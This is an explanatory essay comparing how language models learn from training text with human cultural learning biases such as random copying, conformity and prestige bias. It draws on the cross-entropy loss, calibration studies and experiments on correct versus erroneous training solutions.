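# Language Model Pretraining Compared with Human Cultural Learning Biases

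## How people learn from one another and how a language model is trained

Cultural learning is the way people acquire beliefs, skills, words and customs from one another. Anthropologists, biologists and psychologists have studied it with mathematical models since the 1970s, and later with experiments, and they find that people copy selectively, favouring some practices and some teachers over others. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also acquires most of its abilities from material that people wrote. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, over trillions of pieces. This training includes no instruction to side with majorities or trust admired people. A model might still end up doing so, because the writers of the text did, because training has side effects that nobody planned, or because its developers wanted it. Or it might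 reproduce each belief and custom about as often as people write it down.

### Culture as a second inheritance system

A child gets its genes from two parents at conception, but picks up its language, table manners and views on God from many people over many years. Dual-inheritance theorists treat this learning as a second inheritance system that runs alongside the genetic one and interacts with it. For example, once people in some regions kept cattle for milk, natural selection there favoured genes that let adults digest it. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, traces the theory's mathematical framework to two books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and one by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985.

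The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture as typical of this tradition. They define culture narrowly, as information that can affect what individuals do and that individuals get from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other social learning. On this definition, individuals hold culture, and a remark about "Cornish culture" summarizes what many Cornish people know and do.

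Cultural variants are the alternatives open to a person at any one point, such as a bow or a blowgun for hunting, or one greeting or another. Theorists specify a rule by which individuals pick among variants, then work out how each variant's share changes when a whole population follows the rule. This method does not require variants to behave like genes. People miscopy, and they blend what they hear from several sources, so few researchers in the field now rely on the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1976 proposal that ideas are "memes", units that make faithful copies of themselves.

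### When copying pays

*The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) opens with an expedition that failed because its members lacked local knowledge. In 1860 Robert Burke and three companions set out from their base camp to cross Australia from south to north, with camels and twelve weeks of food. The food ran out on the way back. The survivors came to depend on bread made from nardoo, an aquatic fern they had seen Aboriginal people use, but they did not know how those people removed its toxins. Burke and his companion Wills ate what seemed to be enough and died of poisoning and starvation. A third man, King, lived because a group of Yantruwanta took him in.

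These men could learn by trial and error, but it was too dangerous. Anyone choosing among wild mushrooms faces the same problem, because one mistake can kill. A person who watches what others eat doesn't have to test the mushrooms, provided that the others are right about which ones are safe.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model that copying does not by itself leave a population better off, even when it takes less effort than learning alone. Suppose that some people learn for themselves and others only copy. While copiers are rare, they do very well, because almost everyone they might copy has learned directly from the current environment. As they become common, they increasingly copy each other, and their behaviour lags behind when the environment changes. Their advantage shrinks until they are exactly as fit as the individual learners, and at that point the average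 member of the population is no fitter than if nobody copied. Boyd and Richerson found that the result still holds in several more complicated cases, including when copiers can identify individual learners and prefer to copy them.

Boyd and Richerson also found two ways that copying can raise average fitness. It can let people accumulate techniques that nobody could invent in one lifetime, or it can make individual learning more efficient, for instance because people explore for themselves when that is easy and reliable and copy when it is not. Henrich and McElreath think that both happen in humans and expect accumulation to bring the larger gain. Social learning does best when the environment stays stable for tens or hundreds of generations, because genes can adapt to conditions that last for thousands, and other people's knowledge is out of date if conditions change every generation.

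These trade-offs lead to what the two anthropologists call the costly information hypothesis. When accurate information is hard to get, natural selection should favour mental shortcuts that let people learn useful things from others more easily. It is often easy to notice who holds a belief and how many others share it, and both facts help indicate whether the belief works. A learner who uses them may do better than one who copies the first person they meet.

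### The family of transmission biases

Dual-inheritance theorists call such shortcuts transmission biases. Mesoudi points out that "bias" is meant statistically, as a departure from random copying, and implies no criticism. Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla (2022), in *Unbiased transmission*, give a minimal model of random copying, the baseline that defines these biases. Each of *N* people has either trait A or trait B. In every generation, *N* new people replace the old ones, and each newcomer copies the trait of one randomly chosen member of the old generation. If a share *p* of the old generation has A, each newcomer adopts A with probability *p*.

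On average, then, *p* stays the same, but in any single run of the simulation it changes by chance, and it changes more in smaller populations. With 100 people, one of the traits sometimes dies out within 200 generations, while with 10,000 people *p* stays close to its starting value. Because a custom can become universal in a small community without anyone having preferred it, a rise in popularity is weak evidence of bias.

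Biased learners depart from this baseline in different ways, according to what they respond to.

| Rule of copying | What the learner responds to | Which variants gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased transmission | Nothing; the learner copies someone at random | None, apart from chance |
| Conformist bias | How many people hold each variant | The majority variant, beyond its share |
| Rarity bias | How many people hold each variant | Uncommon variants |
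| Prestige bias | The respect or attention that others show to a person | Whatever admired people do or believe |
| Success bias | A person's visible results | Whatever successful people do or believe |
| Similarity bias | How much a person resembles the learner | Whatever people like the learner do or believe |
| Content bias | What the variant says or does | Variants that are useful, memorable or striking |

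Henrich and McElreath divide learning biases into content biases and context biases. With a content bias, a learner responds to the variant itself, as when people prefer steel axes to stone ones because steel takes less work. With a context bias, a learner looks at who holds a variant or how many people do, and could do so without understanding the variant. Writers in this field usually call the person a learner copies a "model", but "demonstrator" is a safer word because it avoids confusion with language models.

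The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others who study cultural attraction argue that people mostly reconstruct what they encounter rather than copy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Victoria sponge. A guest who enjoys the cake may go home and bake a similar one from a recipe she already knew, so no recipe has passed between the cooks. When people share habits of thought, their reconstructions tend to shift in the same direction, and a variant can persist even though nobody chose it over a rival. An observer who only counts variants may find this hard to distinguish from a content bias. The same difficulty is likely to arise with a language model, which mostly composes new text from what it has learned.

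### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes a family of six open models, the larger of which use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

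penalty = −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the true token a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if the probability was 10%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the program moves on to more text.

Pretraining uses most of the computing power in training and gives a model most of its knowledge. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and four of the smaller ones were trained on about 22 trillion each. The model's penalty during pretraining depends only on how well it predicts the next token. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that, in principle, a model gets the lowest penalty by giving each token a probability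 equal to its frequency after that context in the training text, although real models come close to those frequencies only on some inputs.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. If given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

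Developers combine these methods differently. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 goes through fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 has reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and ends with a further alignment stage. The K2 Team added a middle stage that kept the next-token objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of its largest model for five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning. It merged their weights into one model and used fine-tuning to address the remaining weaknesses.

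After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A user writes a prompt, and the model's probabilities for the next token depend on everything in it. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph about an imaginary village can therefore affect every sentence that follows it without changing the weights.

### Machine culture

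In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and thirteen colleagues, among them Henrich, McElreath and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, applied the theory of cultural evolution to intelligent machines. They use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. In their account, culture evolves through variation (different variants exist), transmission (individuals pass variants on by social learning) and selection (some variants succeed more than others), and intelligent machines now affect all three.

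Brinkmann and colleagues' main example of new variation is the Go program AlphaGo. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it had estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose soon after the match. AlphaGo had practised against itself and could find moves outside human tradition. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with language models, which "primarily learn to reproduce human cultural output", though they acknowledge that a model trained on text from many languages and disciplines may combine ideas that no single person would have encountered. The contrast still holds for the pretraining objective, but it is less accurate for AI systems built on language models, which have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

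Chatbots can transmit culture by serving as "cultural models", the field's term for demonstrators from whom people learn. They combine the permanence of a book with some of a teacher's interactivity, which could preserve knowledge that would otherwise disappear, including languages close to extinction. They can also pass on biases in their training data, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. Brinkmann and colleagues see a risk that people from communities with little text in that data will gradually lose their own forms of expression if they use a model to polish their writing.

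Recommendation algorithms determine which posts, products and people a user sees, often by popularity, and so they mimic the context biases of human learners. People in turn select among machines by choosing training data, picking one product over another, and rating answers during post-training. The Perspective compares this rating to a teacher choosing among a student's solutions.

Much of this research concerns how machines affect human culture. Mesoudi, for instance, asks whether AI is speeding up human cultural evolution. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, distinguish AI as a "mirror", an instrument for measuring culture, from AI as an "engine", a participant that changes it. They consider language models useful instruments because the models capture a culture's aggregate statistical structure, even if the models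 do not reason as individuals do. The accuracy of such measurements depends on how the model first learned from people. If a model exaggerates majorities or overweights famous sources, any measurement that relies on it will do the same.

### Two customs, A and B

In a hypothetical example, 60% of the people who write about when they eat their main meal eat it at noon (custom A), and 40% eat it in the evening (custom B). Each writer contributes one sentence of the same form, so the shares of sentences match the shares of writers.

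A newcomer who copies one of these people at random adopts A with probability 0.6, and a conformist newcomer does so with a higher probability. If the most respected families dine in the evening, prestige bias favours B, and a content bias does the same if evening meals are more pleasant. Suppose developers train a language model on the sentences and give it the opening words of a new one. If the model assigns "noon" a probability of 0.6, it has copied the frequency in the sentences. If it assigns 0.8, something has favoured A, but the probability alone is not enough to identify the cause.

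Pretraining itself may be the cause, by setting the weights so that the model gives some outputs a higher probability than their frequency in the training text. Researchers can look for this by giving a pretrained model a neutral prompt and comparing its probabilities with the frequencies in the text.

A model's bias toward the majority may lie in how it responds to a prompt rather than in how it learns from its training text. A researcher can describe ten households, six of which eat at noon, and ask what a new arrival should do. These households appear nowhere in the training data, and answering does not change the model's weights. A model could closely match the frequencies in its training text and still side heavily with the majority when given such a prompt, or the reverse.

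It may instead come from the developers' choices. The K2 Team chose a web-heavy data mixture because it expected that mixture to give the best benchmark scores, and it used its software to generate roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for training. Neither decision was meant to affect what the model learned about mealtimes, but either could change how often sentences about lunch appear in the training data. Raters who happen to prefer one sort of answer can shift the figure again during post-training.

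These influences mix in a finished chatbot, because post-training changes the weights and the weights determine how the chatbot responds to any prompt. If a chatbot answers "noon" 95 times in 100, the cause may be pretraining or its raters. One way to separate the two is to run the same test on a pretrained model and its post-trained version, as *Represented but misread* does for six open base models. This requires access to the pretrained weights, which developers of commercial chatbots seldom release.

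## Copying in proportion to frequency

Random copying is the baseline for defining transmission biases, but dual-inheritance theorists also count it as cultural transmission, because the learner still gets the custom from someone else. Mesoudi counts any socially learned information as culture, however the learner chose it. A language model that only reproduced frequencies would lack the selectivity that people show, but this alone would not exclude it from the theory.

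### Baby names and the neutral model

Some parts of culture may change mostly by random copying. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, tested this idea with the neutral model, in which each of *N* newcomers invents a variant with a small probability μ and otherwise copies at random. The model is "neutral" because no variant has an advantage. A few variants still become very popular through luck, while most disappear.

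In simulations, the popularity of variants approximately follows a power law. The proportion of variants with frequency *v* is roughly *C*/*v*^α, where *C* and α are constants, so there are many rare variants and a few that are thousands of times more common. The exponent α depends on the product of the population size *N* and the innovation rate μ. A small population that innovates often can therefore produce the same pattern as a large one that rarely does.

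First names in the 1990 US census closely follow a power law. The sample of 6.3 million people had 4,275 female names and 1,219 male names. The exponent α was 1.93 for women and 1.73 for men. In the neutral model, a higher rate of invention for girls' names would explain the difference. From the numbers of names alone, Bentley and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.13 between the two exponents, and records of baby names by decade gave 0.14. Decorations on pottery from farming settlements near Bonn, about 7,000 years old, also followed power laws. Citations of US patents followed one only for patents with more than about ten citations, perhaps because patent offices require applicants to cite relevant work.

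Bentley and colleagues concluded that people's choices in such matters are often value-neutral. Later work overturned this for names. In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2021) followed names from year to year instead of looking only at how popularity was distributed. They used US records of 245 million people from 1935 onward to estimate how fast names grew or shrank at each level of popularity. If parents copied at random, a name's popularity should not affect its growth rate, but names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year, while those given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6% a year. France, Norway and the Netherlands showed similar patterns. Biblical names also did better than others at every level of popularity, as one would expect if parents had a content bias in their favour.

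American parents as a group thus have a mild rarity bias, which the power law had not revealed. *Random copying, frequency-dependent copying and culture change* simulated how conformist and anti-conformist copying affect that law. Strong biases change its shape, but some biases produce a pattern indistinguishable from random copying. Likewise, a language model could be biased even if its text has a realistic mix of common and rare customs.

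### What the training penalty rewards

In the mealtime example, 60% of sentences in the training text say noon (custom A) and 40% say evening (custom B). If a share *p* of the sentences has A and the model gives A a probability *q*, the average penalty per sentence, or cross-entropy loss, is:

loss = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For *p* = 0.6, the loss varies with the model's forecast as follows.

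| Probability given to A | Penalty when A comes next | Penalty when B comes next | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.778 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.848 |

The loss is lowest when the forecast *q* equals the share *p* in the text. Its slope with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is negative when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and positive when *q* is above *p*. A conformist forecast of 0.9 lowers the loss on the 60% of sentences about noon but raises it far more on the other 40%. As *q* approaches 1, the loss on those other sentences grows without limit.

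Even a model whose probabilities match the data perfectly has a loss of 0.673. This is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove without more information. With any number of alternatives, the loss equals the entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match those of the data.

This result depends on the logarithm. Suppose a forecaster instead had to name one custom for each sentence and scored a point for each correct guess. The best strategy would be to say "noon" every time, which would be right 60% of the time. Saying "noon" on a random 60% of occasions and the other custom the rest of the time would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Unlike the pretraining loss, this scoring rule encourages the forecaster to side with the majority.

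However, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text may not match those in the population. One person's hundred posts about lunch count a hundred times, duplicated pages are counted repeatedly, and people who write nothing are left out. Even a model that copied its training text without bias could therefore give a wrong estimate of how many people eat at noon.

### Frequencies in context

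A model predicts each token from the text before it, so the relevant frequencies are conditional on that text. Suppose the country in the example has two regions that each contribute half the sentences. In the north, 90% of the sentences say that people eat at noon, and in the south 30% do. The overall figure is still 60%, but a model that used it in both regions would predict noon too rarely for the north and too often for the south.

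If the preceding text reveals the region, a model minimizes its loss by giving "noon" a probability of 0.9 in the north and 0.3 in the south, which lowers the average loss from 0.673 to 0.468 nats. When the clues are weaker, the best forecast lies between these two values. If a phrase is three times as common in northern text as in southern text, a passage containing it has a 75% chance of being northern, and the best forecast for "noon" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The same holds for clues about the writer's age or religion, or about how reliable a source is, if they help predict what comes next.

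Frequency matching is easy to mistake for a conformist bias when the prompt's context is ignored. A researcher who knows only that the national figure for "noon" is 60% may see a model give it a probability of 0.9 and conclude that the model exaggerates the majority. But if the prompt sounded northern and the northern figure is 90%, the model is matching the frequency correctly.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about such conditional matching from the words "may" and "must". "She must be at home" can state an obligation or a conclusion, and "may" can express permission or possibility. In mostly written American English, "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time and "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time. For each sense, the researchers averaged the internal vectors that a model computed for the word in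 example sentences, then assigned each new example to the sense with the closer average.

For isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, predictions from the vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were correct for 99% of the cases where "may" meant possibility but only 26% of those where it meant permission. For "must", they were correct for 99% of the cases where it expressed an obligation and 8% of those where it expressed a conclusion. In a separate set of sentences, where the preceding sentence made the meaning clear, accuracy was at least 95% for all four senses. The contrast was much the same for Pythia, a larger open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

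This fits a learner that falls back on the more common sense only when the context does not help. But the method classifies vectors and does not measure the probability a model gives each sense, so it cannot show whether the preference for the common sense is proportionate or exaggerated. Başar and colleagues also took their frequencies from earlier studies of English rather than from the models' training text. Four much smaller models, two trained on about five million words of speech to children and two on a similar amount of Wikipedia text, did not consistently favour the common sense.

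### Storing a distribution and adopting a variant

In the neutral model, each newcomer ends up with one variant. A person in the mealtime example usually eats at noon or in the evening, and will probably do the same tomorrow. A pretrained language model can retain both customs, with a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, so in this respect it resembles a generation of newcomers more than any one of them.

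People also remember how common different behaviours are, even when they have a settled habit of their own. Someone who always eats at noon may know that two in five neighbours eat in the evening. A pretrained model's probabilities are closer to this knowledge of others than to the person's own habit, although they are about which words people write.

A user who asks for text gets one version at a time. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, describes several ways for software to pick tokens from a model's probabilities. Some of these, including changes to the sampling temperature, alter the proportions in which variants appear. If the software draws from the unaltered probabilities, a model that assigns "noon" a probability of 0.6 will write "noon" in about 60% of separate conversations. Each answer is then like the choice of one unbiased newcomer,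 except that the choice does not carry over to the next conversation, which starts again from 0.6.

The two kinds of learner also differ in how much chance affects them. Among 100 random copiers, the share who eat at noon will typically differ from 60% by about five percentage points. *Unbiased transmission* calls learning from an earlier generation "oblique", as distinct from learning from parents or peers. Pretraining is oblique in this sense, since people have already written the text. But a model learns from a vast number of writers at once, so chance need not much distort the shares it stores for customs that many of them mention.

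### When half the solutions are wrong

Training may not produce a model that matches frequencies perfectly. To measure how far a model deviates, a researcher needs to know exactly what the training text contained. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ensured this by training models from scratch on invented mathematical text. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. A model that matches frequencies should divide its probability equally between the two.

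In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A solution might go wrong at one step, for instance by simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11. In another version, the errors were coherent. Every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

Researchers usually test such models by pairing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This test can favour the correct answer even if the model has no preference for it. Suppose there are ten possible errors and the model cannot tell which will occur. A frequency matcher gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error, so the correct answer gets the higher probability in every comparison, even though the errors together are just as probable.

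Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and added up their probabilities:

share of correct answer = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong answer)]

Frequency matching gives exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many errors are possible. The results below are averages over four training runs for models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters.

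| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pairwise wins | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability when the alternatives were random errors, nine points more than the correct answer's frequency. In the pairwise test, the correct answer scored 37 points above chance, a margin about four times as large. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the correct answer's share at this model size was 59.4%, and the effect was already present at 12 million parameters.

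Small models also give some probability to answers that never occurred in training, so their low correct shares on the main corpus do not mean that they favoured errors. Krestnikov estimated this leakage with a related corpus that had no wrong answers, where the correct share should be 100%. The largest model reached 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%.

With coherent errors, however, the correct answer had no advantage over the false rule at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions tended to be shorter, and shorter strings are more probable. For solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. When Krestnikov raised the false rule's frequency to 60% of solutions, the smallest model gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80% of solutions, it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem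 has only one possible wrong answer.

The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture gave the true paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

Repeated random errors, however, reduced the correct answer's share less than frequency matching would predict. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36% of the time.

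### The withdrawn compression explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation relied on the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text with the model. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. A learner that favours short descriptions should therefore prefer the correct answers, and its preference should grow as the system behind the false answers becomes more complicated.

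The first version of the paper supported this with an experiment that gave each type of problem several false rules and chose one at random each time. Going from one false rule to two raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 79%. But when Krestnikov later measured the same models against all wrong answers, the correct share hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The pairwise score had risen because the second rule split the probability of error between two answers.

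Another experiment used a single false rule with a table of 1 to 64 numbers that a model would have to memorise. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments had identified compression as the mechanism, but kept compression as a possible interpretation.

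The version with a one-number table is also an exception to the finding about coherent errors. It is a single consistent rule, yet the correct answer received more than half of the probability at every size. Consistency therefore cannot be the only reason a false rule persists, though Krestnikov has no established explanation for this exception.

A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were. It tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems they had not seen in training. In one corpus, the errors were random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the correct product, a pattern that a model could learn. Krestnikov scored both against the same kind of list of possible errors. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 43.1% to 44.7% with the learnable pattern. With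 one false rule for all problems, it stayed close to 50%.

The learnable pattern clearly mattered, but it may not have made the models favor the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern. The lower overall share could instead reflect less confidence in the arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

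The experiments suggest that pretraining gives correct answers no general advantage. Consistent errors mostly kept their share, and correct answers gained modestly when errors were unpredictable. That gain does not seem to be what dual-inheritance theorists would call a content bias for truth, because it largely disappears when falsehoods follow a simple rule. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

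### Calibration and rare facts

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers usually cannot list every possible continuation and its frequency, but they can check calibration. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions, looking at the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could harm calibration. Reasoning step by step before answering mathematical questions could also harm it, leaving pretrained models less confident than their accuracy warranted.

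One would expect good calibration from pretraining that rewards accurate probabilities, but calibration is a weaker property than frequency matching. If 60% of all the sentences in the country use "noon", a model that gave the word a 60% probability in both the north and the south would be well calibrated over the country as a whole, yet 30 points too low in the north and 30 points too high in the south.

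Rare facts are a harder test. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. Software checked the 8,913 references against bibliographic databases and scored details such as the title, authors and year. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

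quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Together, *P* and *S* explained 60% of the variation in scores, and 74% to 94% within single families of models. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08. Ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in Llama, Meta's family of open models.

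Smith and colleagues suggest that a model holds more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap and recalling one brings interference from others. A fact that occurs often in training has a stronger signal, which stands out from the interference, and a larger model has less interference. If the signal falls below some threshold, the model cannot recover the fact and produces a reference that only looks plausible. The curve is consistent with this account, but other accounts could also explain it.

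The study recorded each model's most probable answers rather than its full probabilities, and it estimated frequency in the training text from publication counts, so it could not measure exactly how far any reference fell below its share of that text. The results still suggest a limit on frequency matching that is unrelated to a preference for majorities. A small model may lack the capacity to store a custom that only a few writers mention, even though storing it would lower the training loss.

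## Conformist transmission and what sampling does to majorities

A small model that cannot store rare customs will make common ones seem more common than they are. Conformist learners also make common variants more common in a population, but they do it by responding to how many people hold each variant. To look for conformity in a language model, a researcher needs an exact rule for how strong that response must be to count as conformist.

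### Boyd and Richerson's rule

Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2021), in *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission*, give the simplest version of the rule that Boyd and Richerson proposed in 1985:

*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of people with variant A in one generation, *p*′ is its share in the next, and everyone else has variant B. The factor 2*p* − 1 sets the direction of change. It is positive when A is in the majority, negative when A is in the minority and zero when the two are level. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks to zero as people come to agree, since a population with only one variant has nothing to switch to. The conformity coefficient *D* sets the strength of the bias. Learners are conformist when *D* is positive and anti-conformist when it is negative. When *D* is zero, transmission is unbiased and the share stays the same.

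The formula assumes that each newcomer observes three people from the older generation. If two have A, an unbiased newcomer adopts A with probability 2/3, and a conformist one with probability (2 + *D*)/3. If only one has A, the conformist's probability is (1 − *D*)/3. Averaging over all the trios a newcomer might meet gives the formula. *D* cannot exceed 1, because at that value newcomers always copy the majority of their three.

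In the mealtime example, where 60% of people eat at noon, a *D* of 0.5 raises the share to 62.4% in the next generation and a *D* of 1 raises it to 64.8%. These small increases accumulate, so under a constant positive *D*, a variant that starts above 50% eventually spreads to the whole population. If *D* is constant and negative, each variant ends up at 50%.

If 60% of a group eats at noon, an unbiased newcomer, who copies a member at random, will also eat at noon 60% of the time. A newcomer is conformist only if they adopt the majority's habit more often than that, and only this excess makes the majority grow.

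The rule becomes more flexible when newcomers observe more people. Denton and colleagues note that learners might conform to a majority of 60% but reject one of 95%, if they see the first variant as up-and-coming and the second as too popular. When there are more than two variants, one can take over without starting with a majority. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* finds that, when newcomers observe three people each and conform, the variant that was most common at the start displaces all the others.

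### When it pays to conform

Conformity helps a learner if the majority is right more often than one person picked at random. *Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula for how often the majority is right. If each of five people has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two technologies, a majority chooses it 68% of the time. If each person's chance is only 40%, that figure falls to 32%. Conformity strengthens whatever tendency people already have, good or bad, and it does so more in larger groups.

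This arithmetic assumes the five people choose independently. Five websites that copied the same article provide only one opinion, so a majority in web text can be weaker evidence than a majority among people who have each tried something.

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, simulated how conformity might evolve. Their simulated people live in several groups, each in one of two environments that favour different behaviours. Genes determine how much people rely on social learning and how strongly they conform. At the start, almost everyone relies only on individual learning. In each generation, people copy their predecessors or learn for themselves, some move to another group, and those with the wrong behaviour for their environment are less likely to survive.

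John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that strong conformists should be slow to adopt the best behaviour after a sudden change in the environment, because that behaviour is rare at first. To answer him, Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations, in which conformity evolved under a wider range of conditions than heavy reliance on social learning did. When the environment had a 98% chance of staying the same from one generation to the next, people learned socially 67% of the time and *D* was just below 1. When that chance was 70%, they learned socially only 20% of the time, but *D* was still above 0.8. Conformity mostly disappeared once the chance fell below 60%. It was also weaker without migration, because nearly everyone in a group was already behaving correctly and a random person was almost as good a guide as the majority.

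The simulations also suggest that conformity can keep customs uniform within two neighbouring cultures and different between them. If some people in each culture learn from the other, unbiased copying steadily wears away the difference, but conformity pulls each group back towards its own majority.

### How people respond to numbers

The best-known experiments on conformity, run by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, do not measure it in Boyd and Richerson's sense. Asch asked people which of several lines matched a reference line, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Some participants went along with the group, but as Efferson and colleagues point out, participants' rate of wrong answers was lower than the actors' share of the group, so they were not conformists by the strict definition. Participants could also see the right answer for themselves, so the experiment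 cannot separate the influence of what they saw from the influence of the group.

Efferson and colleagues removed this conflict. They had 70 students in Zurich choose repeatedly between two technologies, red and blue, one of which paid more on average. Thirty of the students saw their own earnings after each choice. The other 40 saw only how many students in a group of five from the first 30 had picked each colour, and learned their own total earnings at the end.

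Of these 40 social learners, 28 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices closely fitted a conformist rule. When three of the five learners pick red, the fitted rule gives red a probability of about 75%, well above the 60% who picked it. The other 12 hardly responded to how many learners picked red. This cost them money, since the learners they were watching improved by about 30 percentage points over each block of 25 rounds.

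The experiment could not show whether the conformists liked to match others or had worked out that doing so brought rewards. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* favours an explanation of the second kind, in which people learn strategies such as copying the majority through the same general reward learning they use elsewhere. If so, conformity need not be a specialised instinct.

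Other laboratory studies also report conformity. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) tested nine predictions from evolutionary theory about factors such as group size, confidence and task difficulty. It found support for all nine, along with a conformist bias.

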